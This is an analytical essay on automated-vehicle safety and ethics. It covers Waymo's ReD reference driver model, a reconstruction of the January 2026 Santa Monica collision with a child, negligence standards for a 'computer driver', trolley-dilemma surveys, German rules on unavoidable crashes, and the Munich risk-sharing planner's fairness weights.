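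In one simulation, ReD was following another car at 15 metres per second when that car braked hard. ReD took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its simulated foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three kinds of conflict:

| Conflict | Human data | How well ReD matched |
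|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Earlier studies of brake response times, and braking recorded in real traffic | Followed the human trends in response time and braking force |
| An oncoming car swerves into the lane | A driving simulator in Leeds, with 21 or 22 people for each of three swerve angles | Chose similar escape routes and crashed in the same situations, but steered at least half a second late at the shallowest angle |
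| A car turns right into the lane without yielding | A driving simulator in Guelph, Canada, with 26 people for each of two versions | Median response times mostly within 0.2 seconds |

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two conflicts, then ran it unchanged on the third. The Canadian result is therefore the best evidence that it works beyond the cases used to build it. ReD varied less than real people do. It also has no counterpart to the roughly one in ten participants who crashed without any noticeable reaction in the harder Canadian version.

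Waymo presents ReD as a model of a "careful and competent" driver, but the published tests support only the claim that it resembles human drivers. The simulator participants were ordinary people, and ReD reproduces their failures. When the oncoming car swerved at the middle angle, most participants crashed, and ReD crashed in 82 percent of its runs. When ReD could evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52 percent. A driving system that crashed in 60 percent of these runs would therefore beat the benchmark but do worse than the version of ReD that evaluated more plans.

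ReD's bias towards predicting that other drivers will follow the rules causes a similar problem. When the researchers removed this bias, the model reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash at the Canadian intersection, but it was unrealistically timid in ordinary traffic. Still, Koopman and Widen argue that an automated car should expect foreseeable violations, such as speeding, entering an intersection just after the light turns red, or crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A careful driver is probably more wary of others than ReD but less timid than the version without the bias.

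Waymo also says that ReD can show how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. That is plausible, because the model gives weight to safety margins and an earlier version accounted for areas the driver couldn't see. However, the comparisons with human data cover only conflicts with visible vehicles, and none with pedestrians. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check the model and test it on other cases.

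### The crash in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and the school. The car had dropped off a passenger at the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

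Police said the student crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

Waymo said that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes both claims. The NTSB's findings confirm the 17 mph but give no impact speed, so the public evidence for the other two figures is Waymo's own statement. Waymo did not name the model in that statement, but it was probably NIEON, because the ReD paper was not accepted by a journal until May.

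The investigation NHTSA opened on 28 January covers the car's braking and also whether it "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also lists the car's behaviour in school zones, its adherence to speed limits and its response after the impact. The NTSB's preliminary findings, released on 3 March, do not determine the probable cause.

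### Working backwards from the speeds

The three speeds are enough for a rough reconstruction. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v*<sub>1</sub> to speed *v*<sub>2</sub> covers a distance of

*d* = (*v*<sub>1</sub>² − *v*<sub>2</sub>²) / 2*a*.

If both the car and the simulated human brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared on the dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The simulated human must therefore have started braking 2.3 metres later than the car did. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, Waymo's claim implies that its car reacted about 0.3 seconds faster than an attentive person would have.

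The lower speed is a real advantage, since a car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph. But the comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph.

Suppose the car took 0.3 seconds to start braking and the human in Waymo's comparison would have taken 0.6 seconds. On those assumptions, the car covered 2.3 metres before braking and 3.6 metres while braking, so the girl was about 5.9 metres away when she came into view. A human with the same 0.6-second reaction time, but approaching at 12 mph, would cover 3.2 metres before braking and 2.1 metres while braking, and would stop about 0.6 metres short of her.

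The 0.3-second difference follows from Waymo's figures and the assumed braking, but the two reaction times are guesses. A human delay of 0.6 seconds is quick, as even ReD takes about a second to brake in its most urgent conflicts. Other guesses hardly change the result:

| Car's delay | Human's delay | Distance to the girl | Highest speed from which the human could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 4.4 m | 12.3 mph |
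| 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 5.9 m | 13.0 mph |
| 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 8.9 m | 13.9 mph |

Under all three assumptions, the human at 12 mph stops in time, and Waymo's car would too if it approached at 16 mph instead of 17. Such a small reduction in speed matters this much because a car loses most of its speed in the last few metres of braking.

The calculation also assumes that the slower driver would have been just as close to the girl when she appeared, but someone who had slowed down earlier would probably have been farther back. The girl was crossing from the car's left and had almost cleared its path when its right side hit her, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her even without stopping.

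The choice of reference driver can matter as much as the speed. The simulated driver in the first UN model takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, and a car at 17 mph travels 8.7 metres in that time. If the girl was 5.9 metres away, that driver would have hit her at the full 17 mph. The UN model is for motorways, but the example shows that a slow-reacting reference driver can easily make a driving system look good.

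The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably exceeded the lower limit moments earlier, but the published speed doesn't establish this. If the girl appeared when the car was 5.9 metres from her, it had already travelled about 6 metres past the 15 mph zone. Mild acceleration of 1 metre per second squared would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance. The car's speed record should show whether it was speeding in the 15 mph zone.

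### Would a careful driver have slowed down?

Koopman objects to Waymo's comparison, arguing that a careful driver slows down before any child appears. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) presents his argument and largely agrees with it for this crash. There were double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and children nearby, and an experienced driver would have recognised the danger.

The stopping calculation supports part of this argument, because driving 5 mph slower would very probably have prevented the collision, but it can't establish that a careful driver would have gone that slowly. Covering 50 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 would have taken only 2.7 seconds longer. Measuring how fast alert drivers pass the school at drop-off time would test Koopman's claim better than intuition.

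Standard safety tests don't measure this kind of caution well. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) complain in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that virtual tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and lack a comprehensive way to assess good driving. A test that starts when the child becomes visible takes the car's approach speed as given, although that speed mattered most in Santa Monica.

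One objection to Koopman's standard is hindsight. After any crash, somebody can say that the car should have been going more slowly, so no driving system could ever be cleared. But engineers can set a cautious speed in advance. If a child might step out at distance *d*, and the driver takes time *t* to react, the car can stop in time only if

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*.

With the figures used above, that means a speed of no more than 13 mph. Such a limit clearly applies outside a school at drop-off time, but it is harder to decide where else to apply it. Most city streets have parked cars that could hide a child, and a self-driving car that slowed down for all of them would crawl everywhere. Someone has to decide how likely a child must be before the car slows down, which is the same kind of judgement as Uber's choice about false alarms.

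*Better Than Whom?* proposes fixed requirements for easy cases, such as school zones during operating hours and active construction sites. In other cases, companies would have to disclose what their systems perceived and how they responded, and regulators would state in advance that a bad outcome does not by itself imply fault. Santa Monica already had a fixed requirement, a 15 mph zone, but it ended just before the crash site. On the assumptions above, Waymo's car would have reacted fast enough to stop in time from 15 mph, whereas an attentive human would still have hit the girl at about 10 mph.

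Changing Lanes also warns that companies might respond to a stricter standard by avoiding complicated streets, where any crash would be hard to defend. Its other objection is the harm that delay would cause. Both are reasonable concerns about a broad, vague standard, but they are much weaker objections to lower speeds near schools, which a company could introduce through a software update while its cars stay in service.

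### Negligence and the "computer driver"

The test for negligence is whether someone drove with ordinary care in the circumstances. Those circumstances include the approach, so the test is as broad as Koopman's view. It applies to the single act rather than the driver's record, so Waymo's low crash rate does not rebut a claim that its car drove carelessly on 24th Street.

Koopman and Widen propose holding the "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible when the computer breaches that duty. In their example, a car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer's advertising encouraged. The police arrest the owner, but under the proposal the manufacturer would be responsible for the driving instead. A human who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is automatically negligent under a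 doctrine called negligence per se, and the same rule would apply to the computer driver.

The main alternative is product liability, which Germany's ethics commission favoured. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, which can mean a long and expensive argument about software. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability as an option for compensation but add ordinary negligence claims, because these are quicker and cheaper for everyday crashes. In a negligence claim, the injured person could point to what the car did without finding the faulty code.

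In Santa Monica, such a claim would depend on facts that the public doesn't yet have. If the car's records showed that it had exceeded 15 mph inside the school zone, negligence per se might establish carelessness, but the claimant would still have to show that the speeding caused the injury. If the car had obeyed every limit, the claimant could still argue that a prudent driver would have gone more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school. The stopping calculation would help show that the lower speed would have prevented the injury. Waymo could reply that prudent drivers commonly pass that spot at 17 mph. If that were true, the car's driving might not have been negligent, even though a slower car would have missed her.

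Investigators can examine a self-driving car's records in detail but can't read a human driver's mind, so a company might complain that the machine faces a harsher test than a person. *Better Than Whom?* answers that investigators would inspect human drivers' thoughts if they could. The records are much better evidence of care than a driver's recollection, because they could show whether the software had registered the school, the guard and the children and slowed the car in response.

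A self-driving car may have driven carelessly even if the other driver was more at fault. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turned across the path of a speeding car at night. The robotaxi had predicted that the other car would slow down and turn off, because road markings required it to. When the other car kept coming, the robotaxi stopped in its lane, and they collided. The company considered the speeding driver more at fault, but Koopman and Widen think the turn itself was too risky. A careful human who took over when the robotaxi stopped might well have crashed too, but one who took over a few seconds earlier could have waited for the other car to pass.

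## Should a car be programmed to choose whom to hit?

Reference driver models are little help in a dilemma, when the car can only choose whom to harm. Philosophers discuss such choices using the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A human driver facing such a choice acts on instinct, but engineers can decide in advance what a car will do, and many people have concluded that they must do so.

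### Approving of a car but not buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

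Participants were much less keen to own such a car. They rated their likelihood of buying different cars on a scale up to 100, and the median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers but 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to save more people. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for the participants' own cars.

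People want other people's cars to minimise deaths and their own to protect them, which Bonnefon and colleagues call a social dilemma. The standard remedy for such a problem is a legal requirement, but participants disliked the idea. Their agreement with a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers averaged less than 50 out of 100, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. Such a law might therefore cause more deaths than it prevents by putting people off a safer technology.

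Participants in these surveys were paid 25 cents, were not a representative sample of Americans, and were answering questions about a product that nobody could yet buy. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) also found a significant gap between approving and buying, among 460 people in China. The gap probably matters less for robotaxis, because their passengers choose a ride rather than a car. If Koopman is right, Waymo's cars have no passengers to sacrifice on about half of their miles in California.

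### The Moral Machine

The largest study of crash dilemmas was an online game called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw two outcomes of an unavoidable crash and clicked on the one they preferred. In one example, a car's brakes fail as it approaches two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Staying on course kills all three, while swerving kills the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

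*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that people from 233 countries and territories made in a game about whom a self-driving car should spare. The game varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The study measured how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scene. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than older ones. If every such choice set young against old, people spared the young about three times out of four.

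The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

| Preference | Worldwide | Differences between countries |
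|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Strong | Much weaker in the Southern group |
| More lives over fewer | Strong | Stronger in individualistic cultures |
| Young over old | Strong | Much weaker in the Eastern group, stronger in the Southern |
| Legal over illegal crossing | Moderate | Weaker in poorer countries and those with a weaker rule of law |
| Women over men | Weaker | Strong in the Southern group |
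| High over low social status | Weaker | Stronger in countries with more economic inequality |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | Similar in all three groups |

Respondents' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion affected the strength of these preferences but never reversed one.

The sample is the easiest part of the study to criticize, because respondents chose to take part and needed internet access. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told Inside Science that who the right people are to make such decisions is an interesting question. Awad and colleagues concede that their sample may not match any country's population. They point out that players in culturally similar countries gave similar answers, which random clicking would not produce, but this doesn't show that the players were typical of their countries.

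The forced choice is a more serious problem. The game had no button for treating everyone equally, so a player who thought age was irrelevant still had to kill either the old or the young. Such a player could follow a neutral rule, such as never swerving, but we still can't tell from a large average preference for the young how many people want cars to act on it. The example above also disables the brakes, which removes the most useful option in real driving. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a later review, describes research in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that gave the best outcome.

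### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

Germany had official rules on these questions before the Moral Machine results appeared. Its transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and others, including executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The 20 rules in the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) begin with prevention: manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise in the first place. If a crash is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 covers choices between people:

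- The car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The second and third points seem to contradict each other, since a car that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes injure one person instead of several. The commission answers that the car is programmed before the journey, when nobody knows who the victims will be. A program that lowers everyone's risk equally is therefore in everyone's interest, including the people it later harms, just as vaccination is in the interest of the few who react badly to it. A commission member made the same distinction in an interview with Just Auto. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court ruled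 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, but in that case the state can identify the actual people it would kill.

The argument works if everyone is equally likely to be in the larger group. When a car must hit either one person or three, a program that hits the fewest people leaves each of the four with a one-in-four chance of being hit, instead of three in four. But a cyclist usually rides alone, while a car may carry a family. The program would repeatedly steer towards the cyclist, so it would reduce total injuries but fail to meet the commission's condition that each person's risk fall equally.

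The commission rejected any duty to sacrifice oneself for others and any sacrifice of one person to save several. It thought a different rule might apply when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many the car can save, but its members could not agree and asked for further study.

### What became law

Germany's 2021 legislation adopted only part of this. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), added a rule to the priority for human life described earlier. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, its accident-avoidance system may not give further weight to personal features. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, confirms that German law now prohibits decisions based on such features.

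The bill's clause on accident avoidance omits the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the protection for people who take no part in creating the risk, and it doesn't mention counting victims. A manufacturer could argue that a system "designed" to reduce harm should hit one person rather than three, and an opponent could answer that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids it. The government said it preferred a general framework because rules for individual dilemmas would always be incomplete.

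Even the ban on personal features could be difficult to enforce. Under the bill, the manufacturer declares that the car complies, and the car's keeper stores data from accidents and near misses. The list of data includes position, speed, acceleration and software version, but not how the car classified the people around it. An investigator would need more than these data to find out whether age had influenced a decision.

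### Do dilemmas mislead?

Many researchers think the debate is about the wrong problem. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car differs from facing a runaway tram, because many people make the decision in advance, under uncertainty, and are legally responsible for it. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 for studying mundane situations instead. Suryana and colleagues cite two of his examples, a crosswalk with a poor view and a left turn across oncoming traffic. The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his co-authors add that a real dilemma would be rare and hard for a car to detect or act on.

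Waymo's record gives a rough idea of how rare these dilemmas would be. Its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, and a life-and-death dilemma would nearly always end in such a crash. If a fleet with the same record drove 80 percent of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, it would have about 29,000 such crashes. If one in a thousand of those offered a real choice of victim, there would be 29 dilemmas a year. The one in a thousand is a guess, but the result supports both sides. Almost no passenger would ever experience a dilemma, but Bonnefon and colleagues reply that rare events are bound to occur once millions of cars are on the road.

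The mature fleet in the earlier example saves 28,800 lives a year, or about 79 a day. If a compulsory rule saved one life in each of the 29 dilemmas a year but delayed that fleet by one day, it would take nearly three years to make up for the lives lost to the delay.

These dilemmas are rare, but a more serious problem is that they present the outcome of a crash as certain. In the Moral Machine, players knew exactly who would die. The German commission accepted that no car could yet predict the harm from a crash so reliably. Uber's software in Tempe never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it could not have applied a rule about pedestrians' ages.

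Braking is usually the best response because a car's tyres have limited grip, and any grip used for steering reduces what is left for braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) when three people appear 12 metres ahead, with one person standing beside the road. If it brakes in a straight line at 7 metres per second squared, it reaches the three at about 17 mph. If it divides its grip equally between braking and steering, it can swerve about two metres, but it brakes at only 4.9 metres per second squared and hits the one person at about 23 mph, with nearly twice the energy. Swerving is then not obviously better, particularly if some of the three might jump clear. If the car had begun braking 0.3 seconds earlier, it would have stopped in time.

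### What dilemmas are good for

Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, replied to the critics in 2020 that unrealistic dilemmas can still be useful because they isolate moral principles that any design has to apply, much as a physics problem leaves out friction to isolate a single force. For example, the designers of a planner that chooses the trajectory with the lowest total penalty must decide whether harm to a passenger counts as much as harm to a pedestrian, and whether two injuries count twice as much as one. A company makes these decisions even if it never discusses a dilemma, and they affect how close its cars pass to cyclists in everyday driving.

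Keeling is right that a dilemma can reveal whether a factor should count at all. If it is wrong to kill an old man rather than a young one because of his age, it also seems wrong for a car to pass closer to him because of his age. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues is consistent with that judgement, since it leaves age and gender out of its harm estimate.

Dilemmas are much less useful for deciding how much weight to give a factor when the probabilities are small. Many people who would refuse to kill one person to save three would accept a slightly higher risk to one person to spare three others a larger risk. They have to, because all driving imposes some risk on others. The German commission relied on the same difference when it banned offsetting but left room for programming that reduces injuries. Sharing such risks fairly is therefore a separate problem that answers about certain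 deaths cannot solve.

### One setting for everyone, or a choice for each owner?

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 for a mandatory ethics setting, the same in every car. Their reason is that individual choice would probably create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off. Suppose every dilemma sets one passenger against three pedestrians, and people spend their time equally in each role. For each dilemma that you meet as the passenger, you meet three as one of the pedestrians. Your relative risk of death is then:

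| | Other cars save the greater number | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car saves the greater number | 1 | 4 |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 3 |

Whatever other people choose, you are safer in a car that protects you. But if everyone chooses such a car, everyone's risk is 3, when a common setting could have reduced it to 1.

The argument assumes that people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. Someone who always travels by car faces no risk in these dilemmas when all cars protect their passengers, but certain harm under the common setting, and so has no selfish reason to accept it. A mandatory setting then has to be justified by fairness to pedestrians, which is a good reason but a different one from self-interest. Bonnefon and colleagues also found that people are reluctant to buy such cars, which a mandatory setting would have to overcome.

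Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed the opposite in the same year. Their "ethical knob" would let the user choose a setting between full altruism and full egoism, with impartiality in the middle. The user, rather than a programmer or the state, would then make the moral choice, as a human driver does now. The German commission shared some of this concern. It imagined a car on a hillside road that must either drive over a cliff or endanger children playing ahead. It worried that if a programmer decided what the car should do, even correctly, drivers would lose the choice about their own death.

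The objection to the knob is that its egoistic half would put pedestrians at risk without giving them any say in the setting. Rule 9 seems to exclude that half. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a study of attitudes in Britain and Japan, interprets the rule as forbidding a car to sacrifice pedestrians to save its occupants. The altruistic half is easier to defend because people may accept danger to protect others, but this applies only when they are travelling alone, since an owner can't consent on behalf of a child in the back seat.

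A robotaxi passenger could in principle choose a setting for each trip, but the operator would better understand what the choice meant. When the German government drafted its bill, it assumed that private citizens would not own driverless vehicles in the foreseeable future. For fleets, either the company or the law would in practice determine the setting. The law should set at least the outer limits, because pedestrians are not the company's customers but can influence the law by voting.

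### Can a majority justify a rule?

Surveys don't reveal a single public preference on which the law could be based. Participants in the American surveys approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but declined to buy them and opposed making them compulsory. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked people to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The answers depended strongly on the role. People tended to protect themselves even when there were clearly more people on the other side, although this tendency weakened as more lives were at stake.

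A government could ask people to answer as observers, which would remove some of the self-interest but not the prejudice. Moral Machine players tended to spare executives over homeless people, and the preference for high status was stronger in unequal countries. Few people would accept a law that required cars to hit homeless people, even if a large majority had expressed that preference. The German legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) warns in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth less. Training a car's software on human preferences would reproduce these prejudices unless somebody removed them.

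Awad himself told Inside Science that experts need not follow public preferences, especially those they find problematic. This is sensible, but it means that the experts' reasons, not the number of votes, justify the rule. The case for following the majority is stronger when several rules all treat people as equals. Whether a car should brake in its lane or swerve to hit fewer people may be such a choice, provided that the same people don't lose every time.

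Whether a car should take age into account is a harder question than whether it should consider social status. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favoured the young would not permanently favour one group of people over another, and an older person has already had years that a child would lose. German law rejects this reasoning and bans such a rule because it ranks one life above another. The ban also has a practical justification, because a car that misjudged someone's age could kill the person its rule was meant to spare.

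Recent research has turned to ordinary traffic, where people may disagree less. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed 457 professional ethicists low-stakes driving scenes that varied in whether the driver had a good or bad character, obeyed the rules and had a collision. The ethicists tended to agree even though they held different moral theories, which suggests that there is less disagreement over everyday driving than disputes about trolley problems imply. But all of them came from one bioethics journal's mailing list. The driver's character also had the most consistent effect on their judgements, and it is unclear how far that finding applies to software, because a car has a driving style but no motives.

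Manufacturers can act on the strong public wish to protect children without programming cars to choose victims by age. The German ban on such choices applies when a car can no longer avoid endangering somebody. A manufacturer can still make its cars slow down outside a school, where a child might run out from behind a parked SUV.

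## How can a planner share risk fairly among road users?

A self-driving car imposes small risks on other people throughout every trip, but it may never face a dilemma about whom to hit. A good rule for sharing those risks would therefore apply far more often than a rule for such dilemmas, and it might make a dilemma rule unnecessary. An expert group advising the European Commission took this view in 2020, and engineers in Munich later wrote a planner that implements a version of it.

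### Dilemmas as a limit case

Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, call dilemmas "a limit case of risk management". Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-authored the surveys about self-sacrificing cars, chaired the group of 14 experts. The group pointed out that the outcome of each action a car could take in a critical situation may be very uncertain, and that it is hard to say when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma.

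The group therefore proposed a general test instead of trying to specify the right outcome for every possible crash. Under this test, a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's ethical and legal principles, including those on sharing risk, throughout the sequence that led to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. An investigator who applied the test in Santa Monica would have to look at the car's approach to the school as well as its last second of braking.

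The main principle is that cars should help correct existing inequalities in risk. Researchers would compare each category of road user's share of the harm with its share of the time spent on the road. If cyclists accounted for 2 percent of the hours but 6 percent of the deaths, their share of the harm would be three times their share of the time. Policymakers could then require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce that ratio, for example by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more room. The group also suggests extra caution around people with reduced mobility and those whose movements are harder to predict, such as young children.

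This extra protection is allowed only if the car can reliably detect the people concerned and the total harm to every other category stays at or below its current level. The second condition is stricter than the British draft principle, which rules out only a disproportionate increase. The group also applies its safety requirements separately to each new model or software update, so a manufacturer can't offset a bad release with a good fleet average. Nor can cleaner air or less congestion offset extra injuries.

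The recommendations specify which way a car should shift risk, but not how much. A car passing a cyclist needs a number for how much extra danger to an oncoming driver is acceptable to reduce the danger to the cyclist.

### Turning a trajectory into a set of risks

The planner developed by Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich produces such numbers. It generates many trajectories and calculates the risk that each one poses to every road user nearby. It then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and carries out the one with the lowest cost from the highest level that contains any.

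To estimate the probability of a collision, the planner uses a neural network to predict where each road user will go. The network outputs a most likely path surrounded by a normal distribution, which is a two-dimensional bell curve. The planner then calculates how much of that distribution overlaps the space the car will occupy.

The harm estimate uses the curve mentioned earlier, which converts the change in velocity, Δ*v*, into harm. Its formula is

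*H* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*c*<sub>0</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub></sup>).

The term *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on the area of impact. The curve is nearly flat for gentle impacts and then rises steeply. With invented coefficients of 5 for *c*<sub>0</sub> and 0.3 for *c*<sub>1</sub>, and no area term, the car in the earlier passing example causes a harm of 0.11 when it hits the cyclist at 15 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the change in velocity is half as large and the harm falls to 0.03, about a quarter as much.

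The formula has no input for the number of people in a vehicle, so an oncoming car counts the same whether it carries one person or five.

The planner multiplies probability by harm for each moment of the trajectory and keeps only the highest result. It can't add the results together, because the moments are not independent. A cyclist who is riding straight now will probably still be riding straight a tenth of a second later. But keeping only the highest result ignores how long the risk lasts. The slower pass in the earlier example keeps the car beside the cyclist for 6 seconds instead of 3, and the extra time doesn't increase the calculated risk.

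### A ceiling on risk

The maximum acceptable risk is a threshold that a trajectory may exceed only if every alternative is worse in validity. For the car itself, the planner combines the risks of colliding with different road users by assuming that they are independent:

*R*<sub>total</sub> = 1 − (1 − *R*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *R*<sub>2</sub>)…

Geisslinger and colleagues compare the threshold to a speed limit, which also implicitly trades safety against the flow of traffic. An explicit number has the advantage that people can argue about it. However, Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value, and a threshold for single manoeuvres is hard to judge by intuition. For example, if a large fleet made ten million overtakes a day, each just under a strict-sounding limit of one in a million, the expected harm would equal ten of the worst possible injuries every day.

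### Four ideas of fairness in one formula

When several trajectories pass the threshold, the planner compares their costs. The risk part of the cost is

*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>,

where each *w* is a weight. (The preprint prints the last term as *J*<sub>B</sub>, which would cancel the first, but its text describes *J*<sub>R</sub>.) The terms are:

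- **Total risk**, *J*<sub>B</sub>, is the sum of everyone's risk divided by the number of road users.
- **Equality**, *J*<sub>E</sub>, is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- **The worst-off**, *J*<sub>M</sub>, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the people who do worst.
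- **Responsibility**, *J*<sub>R</sub>, is a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger.

The first two terms can conflict. In an invented example, a self-driving car is passing a cyclist while another car approaches. Trajectory A passes close to the cyclist, and trajectory B moves towards the centre line.

| | Self-driving car | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total-risk term | Equality term |
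|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.0037 | 0.0053 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0040 | 0 |

A risk of 0.004 equals a one-in-250 chance of the worst injury, and real risks would be far smaller, but only the proportions matter for these two terms. A selfish planner, which minimises the danger to its own car, picks A. So does a planner that uses only the total-risk term, because A has slightly less risk overall. If the equality term has the same weight as total risk, A scores 0.0090 and B scores 0.0040, so the planner picks B for its lower score.

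Choosing B more than halves the cyclist's risk and quadruples everyone else's. Whether the European group would allow this depends on how much risk human drivers create now. If they typically expose oncoming drivers to a risk of 0.005 when they pass a cyclist, B makes everyone outside the self-driving car safer. If the figure is 0.002, B protects the cyclist by making oncoming drivers less safe than they are today, and repeating it across a fleet would probably break the group's rule.

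### Equal weights, unequal influence

Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all the principles equally in their tests, as an example rather than a recommendation. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the terms have different scales.

In the passing example, the equality term would change the choice from A to B with only a sixteenth of the weight of total risk. At equal weight, it can make the planner choose a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose trajectory C gives three people risks of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.009, while D gives them 0.004, 0.004 and 0.009. D raises the first person's risk and leaves the others unchanged. But because D is more equal, its cost is 0.0057 + 0.0033 = 0.0090, compared with 0.0047 + 0.0053 = 0.0100 for C, so the planner chooses D.

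Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Someone who values equality for its own sake must see something good in making one person worse off for no one's benefit. Algebra shows that if the equality weight is less than half the total-risk weight, the first two terms never reward a pointless increase in anyone's risk, however many road users there are. Any equality weight between a sixteenth and a half would still protect the cyclist in the passing example.

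People who are in no danger can also affect the result. Suppose 20 people are waiting at a bus stop beside the road, with zero risk on either trajectory. Both terms are averages over everyone the car has detected, so the planner now compares the cyclist and the drivers with 20 safe people. With equal weights, A has the lower total, 0.00141 against 0.00147 for B, so the planner goes back to passing close to the cyclist. With fewer than ten people at the bus stop, it would have picked B. It is hard to think of a moral reason why the number of safe bystanders should change the choice. Geisslinger and colleagues divided by the number of road users so that crowds would not distort the weights, but in this case the division causes the distortion.

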